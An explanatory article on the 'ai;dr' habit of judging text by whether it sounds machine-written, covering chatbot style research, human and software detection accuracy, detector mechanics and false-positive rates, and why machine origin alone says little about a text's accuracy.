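# Judging content by whether it seems machine-made rather than by its accuracy

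## The inference from style to machine origin to error

The AI-style heuristic is the shortcut of judging a text's truth or worth by whether it seems machine-made. It has spread among teachers, editors and ordinary readers since chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use. Its popular name is "ai;dr" ("AI; didn't read"), after the older "tl;dr" ("too long; didn't read"). In *AI;DR*, Furze (2026) traces the term to a joke on the social network Mastodon in September 2024. By March 2026 it was on Macquarie Dictionary's watch list, *words to watch march 2026* (2026).

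In one of Furze's examples, Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic in February 2026 with a long public letter. A developer replied online that the letter was tl;dr "but also kinda ai;dr". The developer cited "some of those sentences" as the reason and disputed nothing in the letter. Furze distinguishes tl;dr, a judgement about the effort of reading, from ai;dr, a judgement about provenance that readers make from surface features.

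### Language models, their shared style, and detectors

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that might come next in a text. To write, it picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of mostly human writing. This pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably answer questions. To turn it into a chatbot, developers train it further on sample requests with good answers (instruction tuning), then usually adjust it toward the answers that people chose in side-by-side comparisons.

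Chatbots write in noticeably similar ways. Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025), in *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, surveyed 44 studies and found a formal, impersonal style with more nouns, fewer adjectives and adverbs, and a smaller, more repetitive vocabulary than human writing. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises a comparison in which chatbots used present participial clauses (such as a trailing "revealing a wider pattern") two to five times as often as people did. Much of this evidence is old and narrow, since 25 of the 44 studies used GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and 40 looked at English.

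The resemblance comes partly from what human raters like. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had a small Llama base model and its chatbot version each continue about 9,850 medical abstracts. The base model used the adjective "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the chatbot 51.4 times. The researchers then asked people to choose between paired abstracts matched for length and content, recruiting mostly in Africa because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. The version with more of the words the chatbot overused won 52.4% of the time. That preference is tiny, and they discarded nearly half the ratings for inattention and similar problems. They suggest that training on many such choices turns a slight preference into a habit. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) similarly argues that models use headings, lists and bold type because raters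 tend to score organised prose higher and training selects for it.

Raters can't explain all of the sameness, because some of it is there before any rater sees the model. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, gave a base model about a thousand training examples, including a single metaphor in which time is a sandwich. When they then asked it 100 times for a metaphor about time, it produced a river in 48% of cases and did not pick up the sandwich. It did pick up the sandwich when the metaphor was repeated five to seven times in training. Fortier and colleagues conclude that later training reveals and amplifies leanings the model acquired in pretraining. This concerns ideas more than phrasing. On phrasing, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found base models closer to human style than tuned ones, and suggests that another cause is newer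 models training partly on text that older models wrote. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, found no significant effect of later training on style. But that test had only four pairs of models, and even a thirteenfold rise in the measure for one pair was not significant, so it can hardly rule out an effect.

*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), however, reports that the shifts in style vary by model and genre, so there is no single "AI language". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of the measured similarity among open-ended answers arises because they answer the same question. Some of the similarity survives their stricter comparison, and changing the prompt reliably reduces it. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) describes earlier work on news writing in which human writers differed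 from one another more than each differed from any of the models. The models in that study were base models, and they behaved like an average writer. If chatbots also write near the middle of the range of human styles, some humans will write like them, which would make it harder to infer origin from style.

A detector is software that estimates from the wording alone whether a machine generated a text. Johnston (2026) reported in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* that editors now run submissions through detectors, and that some writers say the results have led to false accusations. Error rates differ a good deal between products, but any detector's output is a claim about origin and contains no information about whether the text is right.

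### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the heuristic runs as follows.

1. This text has features that people associate with chatbots.
2. So it is probably machine-made.
3. Machine-made text is probably inaccurate.
4. So this text is probably inaccurate.

Steps 1 and 3 are premises, and steps 2 and 4 are conclusions. The move from 1 to 2 needs the features to be a good deal more common in machine text than in human text, and it needs a fair share of machine text in the pile to begin with. The move to 4 looks safer than it is, because two "probablys" do not add up to a third. The chance that a text with this style is inaccurate is

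P(inaccurate | style) = P(machine | style) × P(inaccurate | machine, style) + P(human | style) × P(inaccurate | human, style).

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 70% of the texts that sound like this come from machines, and that 60% of the machine texts and 20% of the human ones are inaccurate. Then the chance that such a text is inaccurate is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48, so steps 2 and 3 hold but step 4 is false. If the machine texts are also inaccurate 20% of the time, the chance is 0.2 whatever share of the texts come from machines, and knowing a text's origin doesn't help predict whether it is accurate. The argument therefore depends on the difference between the two error rates, which people usually leave out when they state step 3.

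"Inaccurate" is also ambiguous. A report that makes forty claims and gets one date wrong is inaccurate in a sense, but that error doesn't mean the other thirty-nine claims are false.

The sections on what makes readers suspect a machine and on detection software examine the inference from style to machine origin, and the section on the convergence of human and machine writing covers whether that inference can last. The section on whether machine origin is a reason to doubt a text examines the premise that machine text is probably inaccurate and the conclusion people draw from it. In experiments with AI labels, researchers tell readers that a text is machine-made, which is step 2, and measure how far ratings drop. In studies of unconfirmed suspicion, they measure the drop when readers only suspect it. The sections on false accusations, peer review and the feedback that trains AI models cover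 what happens when people act on the argument.

Many readers go straight from step 1 to rejection. The Observation Deck's *The revolt of the reader* (2026), which defends the habit, describes the telltale phrases as triggering an "ejection handle" in mid-sentence. It cites a survey by Cynthia Dunlop in which 78% of 668 developers reported that they stop reading immediately when they detect a language model, and 71% that they avoid the author afterwards. The respondents were volunteers and probably care about this more than most people do. The article responds that active readers like these are the ones who pass good writing on. That is a fair point about an author's prospects, but it doesn't help estimate what readers in general do.

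A reader can stop reading a text because it seems machine-made without concluding that it is false. In *midtermist12's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, midtermist12 accepts "AI flavor" as a reason to stop reading, if it really is a strong proxy for garbage, but objects to reading the text, finding certain flaws, and then weighing them more heavily than the same flaws in human work. Others in the thread replied that AI text hides its faults better and so deserves a stricter standard throughout. They disagree about whether knowing a text's origin adds anything once someone has read it carefully.

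### Four cases

Accuracy and origin can combine in four ways. The notes below are invented examples about paracetamol, a painkiller with a usual adult limit of 4 g in 24 hours.

| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Human | "paracetamol 500mg – 2 tabs, wait 4 hrs at least, 8 tabs a day MAX" (heuristic accepts: right) | "its only paracetamol, cant hurt you. i take 2 every hour til my head stops" (heuristic accepts: wrong) |
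| Machine | "Adults may take 500 mg to 1 g of paracetamol every four to six hours, up to a maximum of 4 g in 24 hours." (heuristic rejects: wrong) | "Paracetamol has an excellent safety profile. Adults may take up to 8 g in 24 hours, provided they space the doses evenly." (heuristic rejects: right) |

A reader who uses this heuristic will reject a polished, correct note written by a machine and accept a clumsy, dangerous one written by a person. The four steps don't give the reader a reason to trust the human note, but a reader who checks only whether a note sounds like a chatbot has no other way to screen it out.

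The table shows the best case for the heuristic, because perceived origin (who or what the reader believes wrote the text) matches actual origin (who or what did write it) in all four cells. The two failures still occur, so getting better at spotting machine-written text would not remove them. Mistakes about origin add further errors. For example, a reader throws out a pharmacist's correct note because its prose is formal, or accepts a machine's wrong note because somebody added a few typos.

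How much harm this heuristic does depends on how many machine-written and human-written notes are right and how many are wrong. If nearly all machine notes were wrong and nearly all human notes right, the heuristic would work well, with a few exceptions. Whether that is the case is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between dosage notes, legal citations and restaurant reviews.

### Origin, conduct, quality and accuracy

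People conflate several complaints when they say "this sounds like AI", and each raises a separate question that can't be settled by answering the others. Suppose a clinic receives the polished paracetamol note. Its staff could ask who or what wrote it (origin), whether they are allowed to use chatbots (conduct), whether the note reads well (quality), and whether 4 g is the right limit (accuracy).

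A rule of conduct restricting AI-generated content may have good grounds, but a breach of it doesn't show whether the content is accurate. The Observation Deck describes a rule at the computer company Oxide that its public writing must pass the detector Pangram as human-authored, so that readers can be confident about who wrote it. Whether an article complies doesn't depend on whether it is true. Similarly, a commenter in midtermist12's thread describes being banned from Reddit's philosophy forum for linking to a post with an AI-generated image and a labelled AI summary. A moderator can enforce such a ban without having an opinion on the post's arguments.

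The quality of prose is also separate from its origin and its accuracy. Hogan (2026), in *What the AI inquisition means for writers*, recounts an editor's request to rewrite an essay that had scored 20% AI. Hogan lowered the score by making some sentences shorter and "frankly, sloppier". By Hogan's account, the changes brought the essay closer to compliance but possibly made the prose worse, and nobody had asked whether the essay was accurate. Disliking chatbot prose is reasonable. Furze admits to glazing over at the stock phrases of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, even from authors he respects. The dislike becomes the heuristic only when a reader treats an irritating sentence as evidence that a claim is wrong.

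A general distrust of algorithms also differs from the AI-style heuristic. Some people discount a forecast or a diagnosis because a computer produced it, even when it is only a number. They already believe step 3 and can apply it without a stylistic clue. The AI-style heuristic starts from that clue, and many people who use it on others' writing presumably ask chatbots questions themselves.

### The genetic fallacy

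The closest textbook fallacy to this inference is the genetic fallacy, which LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* defines as discrediting a claim because of its origin when that origin is irrelevant to the claim. TALK2CLAUDE's newsletter essay *Argumentum ad machinam* (2026) takes its title from its name for the AI version, which is dismissing an argument solely on the suspicion that a machine produced it. The essay accepts that origin "may call for vigilance" and that it is fair to criticize padding and unclear prose, because those complaints are about the writing itself.

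The words "when irrelevant" matter in that definition because origin is sometimes relevant. The philosopher Kevin Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, points out that if a belief came from a reliable process, one that yields truths much more often than falsehoods, its origin is good evidence for it. But an unreliable origin isn't necessarily evidence against a belief. A magic eight-ball is an unreliable guide to yes-or-no questions, yet it is right half the time, so learning that a belief came from one removes a reason to hold it without giving a reason to think it false. Origin gives a reason to think a belief false only when the process is *anti-reliable*, meaning that it produces falsehoods much more often than truths.

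This is a demanding standard for step 3. Evidence that chatbots err more than careful people would justify checking their output or declining to take their word, but it would not show that a given machine-made text is probably wrong. However, guessing is right half the time only on yes-or-no questions. A process that guessed at doses in milligrams, or at page numbers in a citation, would almost always be wrong, and Klement lists an astrologer's very detailed predictions among the likely cases of anti-reliability. So the more specific a claim is, the less unreliable its source has to be to count against it. Chatbots do not guess at random, and how often they get specifics right has to be measured.

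The relevance of origin also depends on what the reader is taking on trust. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* separates testimony from argument, and within an argument it separates the premises from the reasoning that connects them to the conclusion. Origin can bear on testimony and factual premises, but not on whether the reasoning is sound. The paracetamol note is nearly all testimony, so a reader without a reference book has only the source to go on and is right to ask about it. By contrast, a competent reader can check every line of a proof in elementary geometry. Most essays, reviews and student papers mix testimony and argument, so suspecting that a machine wrote one may be a sensible reason to look up its figures but no reason to reject its inferences.

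## What makes readers think a text is machine-made

A stylistic feature's likelihood ratio is how many times more common the feature is in machine-made text than in human text. The higher the ratio, the more strongly the feature suggests that a machine wrote the text. If 30% of chatbot emails and 10% of human emails contain a certain phrase, its ratio is 3. A feature with a ratio of 1 is no evidence, however often chatbots use it.

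A reader's suspicion also has a likelihood ratio, which is the share of machine texts the reader suspects divided by the share of human texts the reader suspects. The AI-style heuristic depends on this ratio because readers act on their suspicions and rarely count features. The ratio can be close to 1 even when good cues exist, if readers miss these cues or mix them with bad ones.

### How well unaided readers do

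In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) asked 4,600 people to judge whether self-descriptions in job, dating and home-rental profiles were written by a person or generated by a model of the GPT-3 generation. Accuracy in the three main experiments was 50 to 52%, about what guessing would give. Paying people for correct answers, or telling them after each answer whether they were right, did not raise it above 52%.

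Participants agreed with one another slightly more than chance would produce, which suggests that they shared some wrong ideas. Some of their cues, such as repetition and nonsense, were sound. A separate group of raters found 12.7% of the generated profiles repetitive, against 7.1% of the human ones, and found nonsensical content 1.4 times as often in generated profiles. But participants also suspected long words and unusual word pairs, which were more typical of the human profiles, and they trusted first-person language and mentions of family, which did not distinguish the two. A crude rule based only on repetition and nonsense would have been right 58.8% of the time, so the bad cues roughly cancelled the good ones. Jakesch and colleagues then selected generated profiles that had the features people trust. Readers judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that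 humans had written.

Those models are long obsolete, but most people still do badly. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants made 2,318 judgments of news texts and could not reliably tell the output of six language models from human writing. Each participant made only about two judgments on average, so the study can't identify anyone who is good at it.

Some people can reliably recognize machine-written articles. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested nine freelancers on nonfiction articles from American publications such as the Associated Press and *Scientific American*. Each human article was matched with a machine-written one that had the same title and subtitle and a similar length. The first batch had 30 human articles and 30 by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Four of the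 freelancers did not use language models for writing. They flagged 57% of the machine articles and about 52% of the human ones, and rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The other five often used models for writing or editing. Without any training or feedback, they flagged 93% of the machine articles and 3 to 4% of the human ones. In a pile that is half machine-made, an article flagged by someone in the first group would have a 52% chance of being machine-made, while one flagged by a frequent user would have a chance of about 96%.

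The five frequent users then judged four more batches, including one in which OpenAI's o1-pro model was told to avoid the giveaways they had listed. Their majority verdict was right on 299 of the 300 articles. The one error was judging an o1-pro article to be human-written, so the majority never labeled a human writer's article as machine-made.

Individual readers were less dependable than the panel. One caught only 17% of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the disguised ones, having taken contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch. The panel did better partly because its members noticed different things, but readers of essays and forum posts usually judge alone. The panel also had only five readers. Russell and colleagues found one very accurate reader and recruited four more with similar backgrounds, so the result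 shows that experienced users can have this skill but not how many do. It also concerns short, professionally edited American nonfiction and models from 2024. The researchers did not investigate whether the articles were accurate, because accuracy had not been an important cue for the readers. The best human detectors in this literature therefore judged origin almost entirely from the writing.

### What each cue is worth

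Readers' explanations show which cues they believe in, but readers can correctly identify a machine-made text and still be mistaken about which cues distinguish it. Testing a cue requires counting how often it appears in both machine and human writing. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) provide such counts in *SlopBench*. They had 18 models write emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat messages for 112 everyday tasks, and compared the nearly 20,000 results with human writing from before ChatGPT.

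| Cue | Does it separate machine from human text? |
|---|---|
| Stock vocabulary ("delve", "tapestry", "crucial") | Less than its reputation suggests. The frequent users in Russell and colleagues' study mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, but Roongta and colleagues found that the typical 2026 model used "delve" and "tapestry" no more than people did. |
| "Not just X but Y" | Possibly. Accurate readers cite it, but their reports do not give its rate in either kind of text. |
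| Lists of three | Possibly, on the same evidence. |
| Em dashes | Yes, when the human writing is old and informal. That comparison doesn't settle the matter for edited prose. |
| Tidy, vaguely hopeful conclusions | Possibly. Accurate readers cite them, again without a measured rate. |
| Faultless grammar | Barely. In Jakesch and colleagues' profiles the ratio was about 1.06. |
| Polite, formal or neutral tone | On average, but it misleads. The inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study wrongly accused many human articles because of it. |

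Raters found grammatical problems in 14.8% of the generated profiles and 19.6% of the human ones. Mistakes are therefore weak evidence of a human author, and their absence is almost no evidence of who wrote the text, because 85.2% of the generated profiles and 80.4% of the human ones had none. The difference is presumably even smaller in published journalism, where editors correct human writers' mistakes.

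Stock words can be missing from a chatbot's text, because even a word it greatly overuses may still be rare. Juzek and Ward's chatbot used "nuanced" only about once in 20,000 words, so most of its abstracts would not have contained it. Relying on such words also produces false accusations. When the frequent users mistook a human article for a machine-made one, its author had often written "delve" or "crucial".

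Tone can mislead readers in casual writing too. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which used AI-generated Reddit conversations, participants said the machine versions were too polite, formal and positive, and had too little slang and profanity. Much chatbot output fits that description, but so do a courteous person's Reddit posts. A model can also write informally, as o1-pro did when its contractions and slang fooled one of the experienced readers.

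The em dash has the strongest quantitative evidence of any cue. It was the only marker on Roongta and colleagues' list with a large gap between human and model use in every comparison collection. Human writers in the four collections used between 0 and 0.041 em dashes per 1,000 words, while the models averaged between 1.5 and 16.5. Even the lowest rate for any model on any kind of task was twelve times the highest human rate.

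Those numbers are poor evidence against a professional writer, though, because none of the four collections of human text is edited professional prose. They consist of emails from Enron employees, tweets from around 2009, blog posts, and chat messages from open-source software projects. People type such texts quickly, usually without a dedicated em-dash key, and no copy-editor checks them. Roongta and colleagues warn that the gap may reflect typography and the age of the texts. An essayist who uses four em dashes per 1,000 words uses about a hundred times as many as the chat users, and her rate falls well within the range for the models. But the relevant comparison for her is between models and other published essayists, and that ratio could be close to 1. The frequent ChatGPT users in Russell and colleagues' study, who were reading edited journalism, thought that AI avoided dashes. One of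 them cited an article's dashes and brackets as reasons to believe that a person had written it.

Some real differences are hard for a reader to use. In Russell and colleagues' study, 63% of the articles by GPT-4o and 70% of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet included someone called Emily or Sarah, but only one of the five experienced readers noticed. Roongta and colleagues found that models often begin repeated attempts at the same task with the same five words. Mistral Large scored 91 out of 100 on their measure of this repetition, but a person who receives one email from it sees only one opening. Other differences can disappear when the comparison changes. Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey found a smaller, more repetitive vocabulary in AI text, whereas all 18 models in the 2026 tests had a more varied vocabulary than the human collections in all four kinds of writing. Part of that gap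 may come from the shortness of the human messages, but the conflicting results still make a limited vocabulary weak evidence that a machine wrote a text.

### The reasons people give in practice

Outside experiments, readers have no agreed list of signs that a text is machine-made. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 74 high-school and college students in Vermont and collected 11,882 tags that Wikipedia editors had used to mark pages as AI-generated between October 2024 and September 2026. Editors gave a reason for 6,046 of the tags. The researchers did not check whether the tags were correct. Three editors placed about 70% of them, so they don't represent thousands of independent opinions. The reasons do, however, show what people say when they are actually accusing a text of being AI-generated.

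More than 90% of the students thought they could recognize AI writing at least some of the time, but they described it in opposite ways. Some said it was flowery and full of advanced words, while others said it was plain, with short sentences. Some looked for grammatical errors, while others looked for the lack of them. One student said AI writing had both "extremely formal" grammar and many "errors in grammar".

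For a given kind of text, errors and the lack of errors cannot both be evidence of a machine. The overall chance that a text is machine-made is a weighted average of two chances:

P(machine) = P(errors) × P(machine | errors) + P(no errors) × P(machine | no errors).

If finding errors in a text makes it more likely than average to be machine-made, finding none must make it less likely. A reader who becomes more suspicious in both cases will suspect every text. If one reader takes errors as a sign of machine writing and another takes their absence as a sign, they can't both be right about the same kind of text.

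Other contradictions are easier to defend. The students associated AI with neutrality and a lack of opinion, while the Wikipedia editors associated it with enthusiasm and promotional language. Morgenstern and colleagues suggest that both groups are reacting to writing that doesn't suit its setting, since friends expect each other to have feelings and encyclopedia editors expect neutrality. Both groups could be right if chatbots write bland text messages and gushing encyclopedia articles. But then a cue that works on Wikipedia may fail elsewhere. Even so, *Humanizer*, a popular add-on for AI agents, uses Wikipedia's list of signs as a general guide to which patterns to remove from text.

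Many of the reasons were circular. Students said that a text was "AI-y" or "Ai sounding", or that it "just doesn't seem right". Such hunches can be accurate, and the experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study may have had good ones, but they don't give the accused writer or anyone else a specific claim to check or dispute. On Wikipedia, the only reason given in 1,475 tags was a link to the noticeboard where editors coordinate the clean-up of AI text. The link may lead to a careful discussion of the page or to another editor's suspicion, in which case two editors appear to have found evidence although only one examined the page.

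### Which human texts attract accusations

*That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (Miklian and Katsos, 2026) tested whether readers mistakenly accuse human writers of using AI because those writers sound like chatbots. From 25 million comments posted on Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News between 2023 and 2026, the study compared comments that readers had accused of AI use with matched comments that they had not. The prose features that statistically distinguish AI text from human text did not predict which human texts people accused.

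For the first step of the heuristic, this result matters more than the worth of any single cue. Miklian and Katsos found that the human writers whom readers accuse of AI style don't write noticeably more like machines than other human writers do. Research on chatbot style may well find large differences between machine and human text, but readers who complain of AI style aren't necessarily responding to those differences. Proof that models overuse em dashes therefore does little to support an accusation, because the accuser may not have been responding to em dashes or to anything that goes with them. A writer who removes every dash and every "delve" may still be accused.

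The comparison covers only accusations against human texts, so it doesn't show how often readers are right when a machine did write the comment. It also covers only features of the prose, and an accuser may have relied on something else, such as how fast an account posts. That could be good evidence in general, although it would have misled the accuser in these cases.

Miklian and Katsos think accusations now serve largely to police who belongs in a discussion. The share of accusations that used an insulting label rose more than tenfold on both sites, while older terms for inauthentic posting, such as "shill" and "astroturf", showed no such rise. Some of the Vermont students saw accusations similarly. Morgenstern and colleagues showed them an exchange in which one person says that cutting off contact without explanation is never acceptable, another replies that it can be complicated, and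 the first answers, "this feels very chatgpt". Several students pointed to the dashes or the neutral tone of the reply. Others thought the first person just wanted to end the argument.

A smaller experiment suggests that readers may respond to something that the usual measurements don't capture. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot available, and warned 12 of them that an AI detector would scan the result. Then 251 judges compared pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the one they thought a human had written. They picked the warned writer's piece 54.13% of the time. Tabach found no difference between the groups in sentence length, pronouns, vocabulary or overlap with the chatbot's text.

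That is weak evidence of a hidden signal. Several of the warned writers stopped using the chatbot, and none of the unwarned ones did, so in some pairs the judges may have recognized the human piece. Excluding one warned writer who never used the chatbot lowers the figure to about 52.1%, which is too close to 50% to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The original test also treated 1,999 choices as independent, although they concerned only 41 pieces of writing.

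### What "slop" means

"Slop" accounts for 94% of the insulting labels that Miklian and Katsos counted, but people apply the word so differently that the accusation is hard to assess. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 specialists in writing, linguistics, philosophy and related fields to define it. The researchers used the answers to build a list of faults that includes irrelevance, thin content, repetition, unsuitable tone and factual error. Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries, some written by people and some by models. They judged whether each text was slop and marked the faulty passages.

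The editors in each pair barely agreed on their verdicts. Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, was −0.12, 0.11 and 0.01 for the three pairs. Kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer is much rarer than the other, so the researchers also calculated Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by this. The scores were still only 0.07, 0.21 and 0.16. GPT-5 and two other models, using the same guide, matched the human verdicts no better.

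The editors agreed much more about where the faults were. Depending on the pair, 64% to 80% of the passages one editor marked overlapped with passages the other marked. They may have differed mainly in how much they tolerated, since one marked about 13 passages per news article and another fewer than four. Calling a specific paragraph slop is therefore more useful than calling a whole article slop.

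For the short answers, factual errors and poor structure were the strongest predictors that an editor would call the text "slop". For the news articles, the significant predictors were irrelevance, thin content, incoherence, unsuitable tone and bias, but not factual error.

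## How detection software works and what a flag proves

Copy-editors can keep disagreeing about what is slop because they have no known answers to check their judgments against. A detector's flag has a narrower meaning, that a machine generated the text, and researchers can test detectors on texts whose origin they know. They report two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags as machine-made. The false negative rate is the share of machine-made texts that it passes as human.

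### Scoring how predictable the words are

One method uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is. The detector gives the model the opening words, records the probability that the model assigns to the word that actually comes next, adds that word and repeats. It then combines the probabilities into a single number, the perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(word | the words before it)),

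where the sum runs over all N words. If the model gave every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Chatbots mostly pick likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity, and the detector flags texts that fall below a cut-off.

Many detectors add a measure of variation called burstiness. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) calculates it as the standard deviation of a text's sentence lengths divided by their average. Chatbot writing tends to score low on this too. According to the research group Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero uses both measures.

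But people also write predictable prose. A learner of English may stick to common words, and a lab report follows a template. Famous documents are predictable to language models because they appear many times in the training data.

### Training a classifier

The other main method trains a neural network on many texts labelled "human" or "machine" until it can tell them apart, so nobody has to decide in advance which features matter. Emi and Spero (2024) describe how their company, Pangram, trains its detector this way, and Emi (2025) gives more detail in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*.

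1. Collect human writing of many kinds.
2. Have language models write a similar text, a "synthetic mirror", to pair with a human one.
3. Train the network on both, with a heavier penalty for calling a human text machine-made than for the opposite mistake.
4. Run the network over huge collections of human writing and find the texts that it wrongly flags.
5. Make mirrors of those texts, add them to the training data and train again.
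6. Choose the score above which the detector will flag a text.

Emi attributes most of the reduction in false positives to the search for difficult human texts. Ordinary training reaches about 99% accuracy, and most of the remaining errors are texts by people who happen to write like a chatbot.

A classifier can also learn to detect quirks of a dataset instead of machine writing. An early version of Pangram did very well on a large set of Wikipedia articles but badly on articles that staff had collected by hand. The human articles in the large set had oddly formatted pronunciation guides, which the network had learned to look for. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, notes that it is hard to explain the decisions of such classifiers or diagnose their failures. The two methods also overlap. Hao, for example, trained classifiers on perplexity scores from GPT-2,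 OpenAI's 2019 model.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, December 2026) found that the best chatbots now match trained detectors. Hao calls asking a chatbot whether AI wrote an essay "highly unreliable", which was true of older models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram, though the finding that chatbots can match its detector doesn't favour the company. Chatbots also give reasons for their verdicts, though not always good ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models existed. When it used this argument on texts in which AI had written up a person's ideas, its accuracy on who wrote the prose fell from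 80% to 35%.

A watermark would avoid much of this guesswork. The developer nudges the model toward a secret subset of words, and a program later checks whether the text contains more of them than expected. But Hao notes that light paraphrasing can erase the watermark and that developers have to agree to add it. A missing watermark therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

### Windows and percentages

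Pangram's AI-detection score is easy to misread. According to NeurIPS (2026), an AI conference that rejected papers partly because of these scores, version 3.3.2 cuts a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words and gives each window a probability of containing AI-generated text. It flags the windows that score above 0.75, and the document's score is the percentage of windows flagged. If the software cuts a 3,000-word essay into ten windows and flags six, the essay scores 60%.

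That 60% is the share of windows that crossed the threshold, not the probability that AI was involved or the proportion of words that AI wrote. An essay could score 100% if a chatbot wrote most of every page and the author wrote the rest, because a window can cross the threshold and still contain sentences by a person. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* argues more generally that such percentages are detector outputs, and that nobody has independently shown them to be proportions of AI text.

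The score depends heavily on the size of the windows. When NeurIPS rescanned its submissions with windows of about 100 words, the share of papers scoring 100% fell from 28.2% to 2.16%. Some of that drop may come from human passages that the larger windows had counted as machine-written. But smaller windows also make the detector miss more machine-written text. Ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT averaged 100% with the default windows, 91% with 100-word windows and 61.8% with 50-word windows, so a paper with no human sentences can score about 62%.

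Pangram labels a window of text human if it scores up to 0.25, lightly AI-assisted up to 0.5, moderately AI-assisted up to 0.75, and AI above that. According to company figures reported by The Decoder, version 3.0 labels 99.84% of human essays fully human and 0.14% slightly AI-assisted. Someone who treats every label except "fully human" as an accusation would wrongly accuse about 16 in 10,000 human writers, compared with the one false positive in 10,000 that Pangram advertises.

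### How often detectors flag human writing

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching passages by four language models. For each detector, the table gives the share of human passages flagged and the lowest and highest shares of machine passages missed across the four models.

| Text (average length of human passages) | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram |
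|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts (967 words) | 0.45% flagged, 0–3.2% missed | 0.25% flagged, 0–0.6% missed | 0% flagged, 0% missed |
| News (460 words) | 1.0% flagged, 0–1.7% missed | 0.26% flagged, 0–1.0% missed | 0.08% flagged, 0–0.3% missed |
| Amazon reviews (80 words) | 2.4% flagged, 0.5–5.0% missed | 1.7% flagged, 0–1.6% missed | 0.5% flagged, 0–0.5% missed |

These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's cut-off to work best on the same passages they tested it on. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5, Pangram flagged no human passages but missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the machine-written ones, depending on the model that generated them. Originality.ai flagged 0.1% of the human passages and missed 2.7% to 37% of the machine-written ones. All the detectors have more difficulty with short texts. On passages under 50 words, Pangram's false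 positive rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews and GPTZero's reached 3.3%.

Pangram's false positive rate of one in 10,000 is an average over many kinds of writing. Emi's breakdown ranges from 0.0% for film scripts and political speeches to 0.23%, or about one in 430, for recipes. The rate for academic essays is 0.004%. Emi advises against scanning outlines, mathematics, single sentences and text written from templates.

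Other people's tests mostly support the claim. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports that version 3.3.2 flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts published between 2009 and 2018. Wheeler (2026) cites a check on legal briefs that found a higher rate, with one false positive in 800. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, Reagle (2026) reports that Pangram flagged none of 278 reading responses that students had written before ChatGPT.

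Reagle's test found no errors, which is reassuring, but 278 texts are too few to confirm an error rate of one in 10,000. When a test finds no errors in n texts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n, or 1.1% here. The test on web pages is much more informative, since two errors in 20,100 would be surprising if the true rate were above about 0.04%.

Researchers measure false positive rates on old texts because they can be sure no chatbot wrote them. But the people who wrote those texts had never read a chatbot's prose or used an AI editing tool, so the rate for people writing today could be higher. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, Freddie deBoer describes a passage in a post from about a year earlier that Pangram labelled 100% AI with high confidence. He says no language model wrote or edited it. Nobody else can check this, but people scan so many documents that one such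 case would be unsurprising even if the advertised rate is right.

### What detectors miss

How often detectors miss machine text is harder to measure, because researchers have to generate the text themselves and the result depends on which models they choose and what they ask for. Pangram's miss rates vary far more than its false accusation rates, partly because the company has chosen to accept misses to avoid false accusations.

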